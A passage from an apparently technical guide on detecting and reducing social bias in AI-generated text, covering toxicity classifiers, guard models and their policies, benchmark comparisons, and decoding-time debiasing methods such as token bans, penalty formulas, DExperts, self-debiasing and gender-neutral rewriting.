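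Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The later version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless examples, but its results changed little when the test included comments of every length. Results also did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples. These findings support the explanation that the training examples cause the problem, but they also suggest that adding examples helps mostly with comments similar to those added.

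### Perspective's role and closure

Perspective made this kind of scoring available to websites that could not build their own classifier. A site sent a comment to Jigsaw's servers, received a toxicity score and decided what to do with the comment. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, described Perspective as perhaps the most widely used toxicity classifier in industry and named The New York Times among its users.

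The harm a high score can do depends on how the site uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. If a site removes high-scoring comments, gay people will find it harder to discuss their lives there. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish each one as they approve it, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. An output filter usually blocks high-scoring text, and there may be no moderator to correct its mistakes.

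Researchers also used Perspective to measure bias in language models, although its definition of toxicity doesn't require a reference to a social group. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't provide direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to a change in its mission and to advances in AI that have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind. After the closure, researchers won't be able to repeat old Perspective measurements through the public service.

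### Training a classifier on stereotypes

A classifier can learn from examples of stereotypes instead of rudeness. Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023), in *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, combined two research collections into 52,751 examples covering race, religion, gender and profession. Their labels separate stereotypes, reversed stereotypes and unrelated text. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which did much better on their test set than a logistic model based on word frequencies.

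Wu and colleagues then used software that estimates how much each word contributes to a score. For "The baby loved the presence of the caring mommy", it picked out "caring" and "mommy". They took this as evidence that the classifier used relevant words, because the words match a stereotype of women. But the sentence describes one mother and makes no claim about women in general. If an output filter blocked it, many readers would call that a false positive, and it would have the same cause as the high score for "gay".

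*Bias Check* (Bennion, 2024), a small bias classifier for Guardrails AI's toolkit, has a similar problem. In its usage example, which sets the threshold at 0.9, "The movie was great." passes but "Why do men think that movie was great?" fails. The question generalises about men, so a strict definition of bias might cover it, but it attributes no harmful trait to them. The documentation presents this result as correct, so a developer who wanted to allow such questions would need a different standard, and raising the threshold might not be enough.

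### How a guard model applies a policy

A guard model is a language model trained further on labelled prompts and replies. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it receives its instructions as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input for Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters. The input begins with the task, which is to check a user's or chatbot's message for unsafe content. Next come a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and instructions for the answer.

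Suppose a developer wants to use Llama Guard to check the nurse advert containing "she will bring a motherly touch to the ward". The developer's software gives Llama Guard both the manager's request, which is needed for context, and the chatbot's reply, and asks for a judgement on the reply alone. Llama Guard then returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the code of each category that the reply violates, such as S10 for hate.

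Llama Guard can also produce a score between 0 and 1, the probability that its answer will begin with "unsafe". A developer can then choose a threshold, as with an ordinary classifier. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes this scoring method for an earlier version of Llama Guard.

The wording of the categories largely determines what counts as bias. Meta's short list of 14 categories includes "Hate" but doesn't mention stereotypes. An optional longer description from Meta includes an instruction that chatbots should not create content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". The same words appeared earlier in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 2. However, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the official description of the current model, defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people for personal characteristics such as race or sex, without mentioning stereotypes.

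The nurse advert doesn't demean or dehumanise anyone, so it should pass under the official definition. It might also pass under the longer description, which covers only negative stereotypes, because "motherly" is meant as praise. A developer who relied on the official definition might never learn that the longer description existed.

Developers can also add a category of their own. *DynaGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard with an added fifteenth category called "Policy Violations", followed by the developer's rules. A recruitment company could use such a category to forbid adverts that assume the successful applicant's gender. But adding a rule to the input doesn't retrain the model, so a guard model trained on thousands of examples of hate and few of gendered job adverts may apply the new rule less reliably.

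### Which guard models check for stereotypes?

The category lists of current guard models differ considerably on this point.

| Guard model | Developer | Relevant category | Does it cover stereotypes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Hate | Only in the optional longer description, and only negative ones |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Hate; harassment | Has no separate category for them |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Unethical acts | Yes, along with many other kinds of conduct |
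| Granite Guardian | IBM | Social bias | Covers prejudice based on identity, without naming stereotypes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | None built in | Only if the developer's policy covers them |

*TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guard models, lists ShieldGemma's categories as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A developer can't expect a filter with those categories to stop a story in which every engineer is a man. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) used ShieldGemma to filter chatbot replies, with a threshold of 0.5, and some biased replies still got through.

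IBM's guard model checks text against a criterion the developer selects and outputs yes or no. One criterion is "social bias", which IBM defines as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. An optional setting makes the model write out its reasoning first. Version 4.1 keeps the social bias criterion and lets developers write their own. Because bias has its own criterion, a company can check for it without also blocking swearing or violence, and can measure how often each check is wrong.

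Qwen3Guard takes nearly the opposite approach. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its "Unethical Acts" category explicitly includes bias, discrimination and stereotypes, but also insults, threats, defamation and extremism. A developer therefore can't tell from the category label alone whether the model flagged a text for a stereotype or a rude word.

People disagree about what is harmful, so Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". It uses this label when harmfulness depends on the context or on the standards of the service using Qwen3Guard. Developers can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

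The Qwen team produced the controversial label by training models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the resulting model reclassified some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The team labelled texts controversial when the stricter and looser models disagreed about them, and these may not be the texts on which people disagree.

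The choice of mode has a large effect on performance, which the team reports as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with the share of unsafe texts caught. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another collection, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The collections contain different prompts, but the reversal suggests that the people who labelled them also had different ideas of what is unsafe.

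Guard models, like classifiers, can learn misleading associations from their training examples. To stop its model from treating the word "make" as a sign of harm, the Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This is similar to Dixon and colleagues' remedy for classifiers. Developers could use the same technique to pair an insult about gay people with a harmless sentence about them.

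Some newer models let the developer change the categories without retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba with 28 default categories, which its operator can narrow, extend or replace when the model runs. Of the 18 models tested for *TRACE*, only this one and two others produce explanations. The other 15 give at most a category to a developer who wants to know why a harmless reply failed.

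### Writing the whole policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard leaves the entire policy to the developer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. An invented policy for job adverts might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 if the advert violates this policy and 0 if it doesn't. |
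| Definitions | "Gendered wording" means wording that assumes the gender of the person who will be hired. |
| Criteria | Flag gendered pronouns and titles for the future employee. Allow them for named people. |
| Examples | "The chairman will lead his team": 1. "You will report to Maria and her deputy": 0. |

This policy would flag "she will bring a motherly touch to the ward" because of the pronoun, but it would miss "you will bring a motherly touch to the ward" unless the developer extended the definition. Such a gap is easier to find and fix in a written policy than in a classifier's weights.

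A longer policy can cover more cases, but OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best and that checking several policies at once slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which can cause confusion and false positives. This advice is hard to follow for bias, because many sensible rules about it have exceptions. OpenAI recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person, which is impractical for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

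The guide acknowledges that an ordinary classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its particular task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-based model for subtle subjects, for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. Stereotyping is often a subtle subject for which developers lack enough examples.

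A developer can also give a policy to a general language model instead of using a specialised guard model. Otoroshi, an open-source gateway that passes requests between applications and the services they use, has a gender-bias check that works this way. According to Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains gender bias guardrail*, the check sends the message to a judge model with fixed instructions to detect stereotyping, unequal treatment, discriminatory language, gendered expectations and microaggressions, which are subtle remarks that reinforce stereotypes.

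This covers much more than the "hate" category of a typical guard model. It would probably catch the nurse advert, since one of its examples of stereotyping is the assumption that women are more nurturing. The check can run before the chatbot receives a prompt, after it replies, or both. The judge must use a different provider connection from the chatbot. When the check blocks a message, the user sees an error.

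The documented settings let an operator choose the judge and change the error message, but not edit the instructions or set a threshold. The published description of the five problems also makes no exception for quotation or criticism. It gives "As a man, you should be strong" as an example of a gendered expectation. A chatbot might use those words while explaining to a father why his son is afraid to cry, and whether the reply is blocked would depend on how the judge interprets the context.

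### BiasGuard's rules for quotation and criticism

In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) tried to make that judgement explicit. They argue that classifiers rely on surface patterns and miss the speaker's intention, while general models used as judges lack clear criteria and flag too much. BiasGuard, their 14-billion-parameter language model, works through a written procedure before it answers. One of their examples is "These people say that being around Muslims can be stressful, that's ridiculous."

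BiasGuard first identifies the group a text mentions and what the text links to it, for example Muslims and causing stress. It distinguishes groups defined by race, religion or nationality from less sensitive ones, such as occupations.

It then compares the link with definitions of different types of bias. "Muslims are all terrorists" counts as a stereotype. The procedure gives "Africans are trafficking Africans in Libya" as an example that should not count, because it reports particular events. At this stage the claim that Muslims are stressful to be around still looks like a stereotype.

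Next, BiasGuard checks whether the sentence is a direct assertion of that claim or a report of someone else's view, a qualified statement, a rhetorical question, sarcasm or a denial. In the example, the writer reports other people's opinion and calls it ridiculous.

BiasGuard then applies seven rules. The first six ask whether the text

1. generalises about a whole group;
2. relies on subjective words such as "bad" or "better";
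3. uses stereotypes about gender, race, religion or other characteristics;
4. is too vague for its meaning to be clear;
5. excludes a group or treats it unfairly;
6. lacks objective evidence for its view.

The seventh rule guards against excessive blocking. A text that repeats a prejudice is biased only if, taken as a whole, it approves of the prejudice. If it denies, clarifies or criticises the prejudice, it is unbiased. The rule also allows offensive language in a quarrel between individuals that doesn't become an attack on a group. BiasGuard therefore answers that the sentence about Muslims is unbiased, and adds a confidence score from 0 to 100.

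This procedure handles quotation better than a word list or a simple classifier could, but some of its rules would cause problems in an output filter. Opinions often use words like "better" without evidence, and fictional characters rarely support their claims with statistics. The procedure is also too lenient with denials. It uses "Not all X are Y" as its model of a denial, but "Not all women are bad drivers" implies that many women are, even though it denies that all are. The Maria and David sentence might also go undetected, because it names two people and doesn't link a trait to a group.

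Fan and colleagues trained BiasGuard in two stages. In the first, a larger model followed the procedure on labelled examples, and BiasGuard learned from the resulting reasoning. In the second, BiasGuard wrote eight answers to each example, and the team paired answers that matched the human label with answers that didn't. Training then reduced this quantity:

L = −log σ( β log [π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)] − β log [π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻)] ).

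a⁺ is a correct answer with its reasoning, a⁻ is an incorrect one, π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before the second stage. σ is the function that turned z into a score in the logistic model, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. L falls when the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one. On an implicit-toxicity collection, where prejudice must be inferred, accuracy rose from 66% after the first stage to 81% after the second.

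The team compared BiasGuard with other detectors on five collections of labelled text. It had trained BiasGuard on parts of two of them, ToxiGen and RedditBias, but not on the other three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | ToxiGen | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus | RedditBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 35 | 58 | 49 | 57 |
| ShieldGemma | 56 | 27 | 52 | 23 | 30 |
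| OpenAI's moderation service | 61 | 26 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 54 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the rules | 68 | 75 | 81 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B as judge, with the rules | 63 | 71 | 88 | 68 | 71 |
| BiasGuard | 73 | 81 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

BiasGuard was the most accurate detector in the study on Implicit Toxicity, the Gab Hate Corpus and RedditBias. However, much of its advantage over an ordinary judge seems to come from the written rules, which anyone could put into a prompt. On SBIC, the rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58% to 81% and cut wrongly flagged texts from 40.4% to 5.6%, compared with 13.2% for BiasGuard. On the Gab Hate Corpus, BiasGuard was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o with the rules.

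The low figures for guard models partly reflect their policies. Fan and colleagues counted a missed stereotype as an error even when a guard model's categories didn't clearly cover stereotypes. Meta declines to publish comparisons between Llama Guard 4 and its competitors because each follows a different safety policy. A developer choosing a bias filter still needs to know that guard models miss so much bias, but the figures don't measure how well the models follow their own policies.

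Results from a single test can be misleading. A classifier trained on ToxiGen scored 90% on that collection, well above BiasGuard, but only 41% on Implicit Toxicity. Much of the test material comes from social media posts, so BiasGuard's accuracy on everyday chatbot replies may be quite different. Models stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably apply the same rules better.

BiasGuard's explanations also need some caution because, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify the reasoning itself. A persuasive explanation of the speaker's intention may help a developer find a mistake, but it doesn't prove the model reached its answer that way.

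### Checking a fast classifier with a slower judge

A judge that reasons at length about every reply is slow and expensive. BiasGuard, for example, can write up to 2,048 tokens to assess a single sentence. Some developers therefore use a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every text and a language model examines only those the classifier flags.

Dataiku, which sells software for building AI applications, offers this design as a plugin. Its *Bias Detection* page describes a small specialised model that checks prompts or replies for bias based on race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability. Dataiku warns that this model has a "significant false positive rate". The customer can add a language-model judge to confirm or reject each flag, then choose whether to block the exchange, record it for later review or have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

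Suppose the small classifier flags "My gay brother felt like an idiot when he missed his train." The judge can identify this as an innocent anecdote and release it. If the classifier flags 50 of every 1,000 replies, the judge has to check only those 50. But it can't catch a stereotype among the other 950, such as "Women can't be trusted with money", which the invented logistic model missed.

For this reason, the small classifier should err towards flagging too much, and the judge should then remove the false positives. OpenAI moderates content this way, with small classifiers that catch most of the relevant text before a policy-based model examines it. This works only if the small classifier detects the right kind of text. One trained on insults would flag many harmless jokes about idiots but miss most job adverts that ask for a "motherly" nurse.

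## How can fairness rules be built into the generation of text?

A developer can apply a fairness rule while the model is choosing its next token (a word or part of a word), instead of having a classifier or judge examine the text afterwards. A rule can ban some tokens, make others less likely, or control proportions across many replies. If the only fault is a gendered word, software can also rewrite the finished sentence in gender-neutral form.

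### Banning tokens

Suppose a user has written "I am meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet", and the developer bans "him" and "her" as the next word. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| him | 0.55 | 0 |
| her | 0.15 | 0 |
| them | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The software sets the probabilities of the banned words to zero and renormalises the others, dividing them by their sum, 0.30, so that they add up to 1 again. In practice it usually works on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and sets the logit of a banned token to minus infinity. If a banned word consists of several tokens, the software blocks the token that would complete it.

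Renormalising multiplies every remaining probability by the same number, whether or not the word suits the sentence. If the user had written "My mother arrives on Friday", the model might give "her" a probability of 0.90, "them" 0.04 and everything else 0.06. After the ban, "them" rises to 0.40 and "her", the one correct word, is unavailable. The ban prevents wrong guesses about the investor, but it creates a false positive whenever the text has already established someone's gender. These errors are hard to notice because the harmless word never appears.

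Google used a ban of this kind in Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. In January 2018, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing "investor" with "nurse" produced "her".

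Google stopped Gmail's Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. A team of about 15 engineers and designers had tried several workarounds, but Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, said none of them was free of bias or worth using. The ban was in place when the feature launched in May 2018, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *google got rid of smart compose pronouns because humans are sexist*. Lambert said it affected fewer than 1% of the cases where Smart Compose would have suggested something. Google also applied the ban to Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to messages.

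Smart Compose builds several possible endings word by word and shows the best one only if the model's confidence in it is high enough. Chen and colleagues report that Google removed any suggestion containing a gendered pronoun, rather than making "them" more likely. The user may then see no suggestion. A chatbot can't leave a gap in the middle of a reply, so it would have to rephrase or rescale the probabilities of the remaining words and choose from those.

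A pronoun ban also misses gendered nouns. When Google's ban became public, predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

Longer lists of banned tokens have the same weaknesses as other blocklists. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) stopped GPT-2, an early language model, from writing any of the 403 words and phrases that the creators of C4 had used to discard web pages. They gave it 1,225 prompts known to draw out toxic text and used Perspective to check the continuations for six faults, including profanity and threats. On average, the share of continuations with a given fault fell from 39.4% to 27.2%. Threats fell only from 16.2% to 15.4%, presumably because most use ordinary words.

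### Penalising bias instead of banning words

A softer rule lowers a word's probability according to how biased it would be in that place. If p(x) is the model's probability for x and b(x) is a bias score, the new probability is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(−λb(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. In the investor example, suppose "him" has a bias score of 1 and every other word has a score of 0.

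| Next word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| him | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0 |
| her | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| them | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With λ at 0 the model is unchanged, and as λ grows the penalty approaches a ban. The formula also has a precise justification. Of all possible ways to reassign the probabilities, it gives the lowest value of

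λ · Σ q(x)b(x) + Σ q(x) log[q(x) / p(x)].

The first sum is the average bias score of what the model will write. The second measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. A higher λ therefore reduces measured bias but moves the text further from what the model would otherwise write, which can make it less fluent or less accurate.

The result depends heavily on the bias score. If b depends only on the word and gives "her" a score of 1, then a λ of 3 reduces the probability of "her" after "My mother arrives on Friday" from 0.90 to 0.31. A good score would account for the context and not penalize "her" when it refers to "my mother". Most research on this approach has looked for a better source of bias scores.

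### From classifiers to pairs of models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes an early method that guides the text using a classifier's score. The classifier can be a single small layer or just a list of words. At each step, the software calculates which change to the language model's internal activations would raise the score, then shifts the activations in that direction. The language model needs no retraining, but the extra calculation is slow.

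Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two further language models. They trained an "anti-expert" on toxic online comments and an "expert" on harmless ones. If P⁻ and P⁺ are the probabilities from these two models, the combined probability is proportional to

P(x) · [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α.

This is the penalty formula with α in place of λ and log[P⁻(x) / P⁺(x)] as the bias score. In one illustration, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so the combined model moves away from "her", a word no blocklist could sensibly include, and from a likely description of violence.

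The team tested DExperts on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. The probability that Perspective would rate at least one of the 25 as toxic fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Such a rise usually indicates less natural writing, but human raters found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. The older classifier method, tested on 1,000 of the prompts, left the toxicity figure almost unchanged at 51.8%.

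An anti-expert can learn the same false association as a toxicity classifier. In the Wikipedia comments discussed earlier, "gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If the expert and anti-expert had learned only those frequencies, the α of 2 that Liu and colleagues used would divide the probability of "gay" by about 160 before renormalising. Real models also use context, so the effect should be much smaller, but harmless mentions of gay people would still become rarer.

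Schick and colleagues avoided training extra models by using the language model's own knowledge of bias. Their method, called self-debiasing, runs the model twice at each step. One run continues the user's text normally. The other first adds a sentence such as "The following text contains hateful language", which encourages exactly what the developer wants to avoid. The software then subtracts the second probability of each word from the first:

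Δ = p(word, normal run) − p(word, encouraged run).

If Δ is zero or positive, the word keeps its score. If Δ is negative, the software multiplies the word's normal probability by exp(λΔ). Suppose that in the investor example, the encouraged run, which includes a description of sexist text, raises the probability of "him" from 0.55 to 0.75 and makes no other word more likely. Then Δ is −0.20, and with λ set to 10, the software multiplies 0.55 by 0.135. After renormalising, "him" has a probability of 0.14.

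The team asked for biased text in order to avoid it because models of the time handled negation badly, and because people rarely write "The following text is not racist" unless the subject is close to racism. A direct request for text that is not racist could therefore have made the model more likely to write about that subject.

The results on the 1,225 difficult prompts show what λ trades:

| Setting | Average share with a given fault | Perplexity |
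|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Human raters also saw about half as many faults in text generated at the strongest setting, and they rated that text slightly more fluent and coherent than before, despite its higher perplexity.

Results on stereotypes were weaker. The team used pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention and measured how often a model preferred the more stereotypical one. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Self-debiasing reduced the figure from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa, one of the three models tested. But all three became more biased on sexual orientation. The team suggests this is because both sentences in a pair can be prejudiced, as in "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys, so the penalty applies to both and can't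 separate them.

### Scoring longer passages and changing the prompt

A stereotype often takes more than one word to express, so some newer methods score longer passages. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several versions of the next 128 tokens. A second model, trained on pairs of more and less biased answers, scores each version for fairness. The software keeps the four with the best scores, extends each one and scores them again. The original model writes every version, so the wording should stay natural. The method can't help if all the versions contain the same stereotype.

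On continuations about gender, BiasFilter lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias score from 15.8 to 9.3. A version of DExperts raised it to 16.8, and the better of two prompt-based forms of self-debiasing lowered it to 13.6. In conversations about age, BiasFilter barely changed the score, from 19.4 to 19.1. GPT-4 supplied both the first labels for the training pairs and the final bias scores, so part of the improvement may reflect how GPT-4 rates bias.

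Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, instead has a judge explain what is wrong with a word. The judge scores each proposed word for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, it gives a reason, such as that the word implies surgeons must be men, and the model tries again. In one test, the model had to finish a sentence about whom the nurses look to when a new lead surgeon enters an operating room. GPT-4o-mini first wrote "him for guidance", which scored 0.30 for fairness. After criticism, it wrote "her for guidance", which scored 1.00. In another version, in which the model checked itself against written principles, it wrote "them", which also scored 1.00.

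This criticism raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score from 0.52 to 0.92 on 100 English sentences with one missing word each, and from 0.46 to about 0.65 on ten prompts for longer text. GPT-4o-mini also assigned the scores, and no people checked them. It gave "her" a perfect score for a prompt about a surgeon, which is debatable because nothing in the prompt establishes that the surgeon is a woman.

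Checking every word takes time, so Raheem also tried first asking the model whether each word could reinforce a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B flagged 95%. Most of Gemma's flags must be false positives, since most words in a sentence are neutral, like "the" or "walked". The small models in the study also tended to write less coherently when the software interrupted them at every word. Llama 3.2 3B's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 in one version.

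Another recent method removes the information that might trigger a stereotype. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on the user's prompt and on a copy with words for gender, race or religion masked. They then blend the two sets of probabilities. The result is proportional to

p(x)^(1−λ) · m(x)^λ,

where m(x) is the probability with the masked prompt. This is again the penalty formula, now with log[p(x) / m(x)] as the bias score. A word is penalised if mentioning the person's group made it more likely.

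Suppose a user asks for a reference for Maria, and the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.40 and "decisive" 0.10. With her name masked, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30. At a λ of 0.6, close to the team's choice, the odds of "warm" against "decisive" fall from 4:1 to about 0.9:1. Once the reply contains "she", that word can influence the predictions both with and without the mask, which should weaken the correction.

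COFT then keeps only words that are likely enough in both runs. The team sets the cut-off on separate text so that the actual next word is kept at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee does not limit how biased the text can be.

Fayyazi and colleagues compared COFT with earlier methods on LLaMA-2 13B. The table gives the share of biased answers in a question-answering test and the accuracy on school mathematics problems.

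| Method | Biased answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 47.9% |
| Self-debiasing | 22% | 47.1% |
| DExperts-style steering | 20% | 46.8% |
| COFT | 14% | 47.5% |

The extra run slowed generation by about 10%. The team acknowledges that COFT can't detect implicit bias in general, because it needs words to mask. In the prompt about the surgeon, only the words "surgeon" and "nurses" might suggest gender, so the masked copy would probably be identical and the penalty zero. COFT may also weaken useful distinctions, since a good answer about heart attack symptoms in women should depend on the word "women".

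Correcting one kind of bias can make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 experiments on ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tried instructions in the prompt, changes to the model's weights and two ways of removing a "bias direction" from its activations as it runs. Each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the team then measured all four. The score was

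L · min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. The maximum is 100, when L is 100 and S is 50.

The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. In 31.5% of the checks on the other three kinds of bias, the score became significantly worse. Attempts to reduce racial bias, for example, lowered the average score for professions by 3.2 points. The models were small, and the results for religion rest on only 78 examples, so the problem may be smaller in current large models than these results suggest. The results are still a good reason to test a gender penalty on race and religion before using it.

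### Constraining proportions across many outputs

If a judge scores "her" higher for every surgeon, the surgeons in a hundred stories will all be women. Controlling the proportion of women requires a rule that applies to the whole set of stories.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, developed such a rule for software that labels photographs. In their training data, 33% of the people cooking were men. A model trained on that data made the imbalance worse and labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. The team required the share for each activity to stay close to its share in the training data:

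b* − γ ≤ M / (M + W) ≤ b* + γ.

M and W are the numbers of men and women in the model's output for that activity, b* is the share of men in the training data, and γ is a margin set at 0.05. For cooking, at least 28% of the people must be men.

The software can't check this rule one photograph at a time, and testing every combination of labels would take far too long, so the team used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a strict rule with an adjustable penalty for breaking it. The software labels each photograph separately, counts the results, raises the penalty for any rule the labels still break, and labels the photographs again.

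Take 100 photographs of people cooking, of whom the model labels 84 as women and 16 as men. The lower limit requires 28 men, which is the same as requiring

0.28W − 0.72M ≤ 0.

The left side is 12, the number of extra men needed. If the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 for each missing man, it becomes 1.2. Every "woman" label then loses 0.28 × 1.2 points and every "man" label gains 0.72 × 1.2, a relative change of 1.2 points. The model changes its label only in photographs where "woman" had led by less than 1.2 points. The rule therefore affects the most uncertain cases first, and the multiplier keeps rising until there are enough men or the software reaches its limit of 100 rounds.

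The method reduced the added imbalance by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. It still left 102 constraints broken for activities, down from 149, and raised the share of men in the cooking example only to 20%. It can also make individual labels wrong by relabeling a woman as a man to improve the total.

Zhao and colleagues aimed to stop a model from exaggerating the gender imbalance in its training data, so even if their method worked perfectly, two thirds of the cooks would still be women. A rule for generated text needs its own target. For stories about chief executives, a developer might choose equal numbers of men and women or the actual proportions in a particular country. The developer also needs a reliable way to identify the chief executive's gender in each story, and exceptions for requests that determine it, such as a request for a story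 about Tim Cook.

A chatbot also writes its stories one at a time for different people, so it has no complete set to relabel. A developer could keep a running count and adjust the penalty after each batch. A simpler method is to choose the character's gender at random before the model starts writing and include it in the instructions. If women and men are equally likely to be chosen, the share of women in 100 stories has about a 96% chance of being between 40% and 60%. For ten stories, the chance is only 66%, so a user who requests a small set may still get a lopsided one.

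*Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes another way to control proportions without checking a finished batch. When a language model generates rows of data, the method mixes probabilities that depend on a protected attribute, such as gender, with probabilities that ignore it. Suppose a model gives a high income to 40% of the men it invents, 20% of the women and 30% of people overall. An equal mixture would give 35% of men and 25% of women a high income. Putting more weight on the probabilities that ignore gender narrows the gap further but makes the data less faithful to the original pattern.

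These rules can remove a skew that is visible only across many texts, but they can also put the wrong person in a particular text, especially if the software misses a detail in the request that should have exempted that text from the rules.

### Rewriting in gender-neutral form

A replacement word list can turn "chairman" into "chair", but replacing a pronoun can also require changing the verb, as when "She walks her dog" becomes "They walk their dog". The program in *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) first replaces "he" and "she" with "they" and some gendered nouns with neutral ones. It then uses a parser, which analyses sentence structure, to find the verbs that belong to those pronouns, and changes "walks" to "walk". Where a pronoun has more than one possible replacement, the program uses the version of the sentence that GPT-2 scores as most likely.

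The last step is necessary because English pronouns don't match one to one:

| Neutral | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| I met them | I met him | I met her |
| their book | his book | her book |
| the book is theirs | the book is his | the book is hers |

"Her" can become "them" or "their", and "his" can become "their" or "theirs". Changing neutral pronouns to gendered ones is easier because, as *GATE X-E* (2024) points out, the neutral pronoun always determines the correct gendered form once the gender is specified.

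A model can also learn from examples how to rewrite text. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) used hand-written rules to produce pairs of gendered and gender-neutral sentences, then trained a translation model on them. The model made fewer errors than the rules, both on artificial sentences and on real text from different sources.

General language models can rewrite more freely, but this creates other risks. In the tests for *GATE X-E*, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were unrelated changes to the sentence, which damage harmless text, or statements that nothing needed rewriting, which leave gendered wording in place. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

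Even a model that follows its instructions can change a sentence's meaning. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for neutral sentences with the same meaning. One of its examples turns "emotional woman" into "sentimental person", but "sentimental" doesn't mean the same as "emotional", and the new phrase no longer shows that the person is a woman. Removing gender can also make a true sentence false. "She was the first woman to run the bank" would become "They were the first person to run the bank", which is false if men ran it before her.

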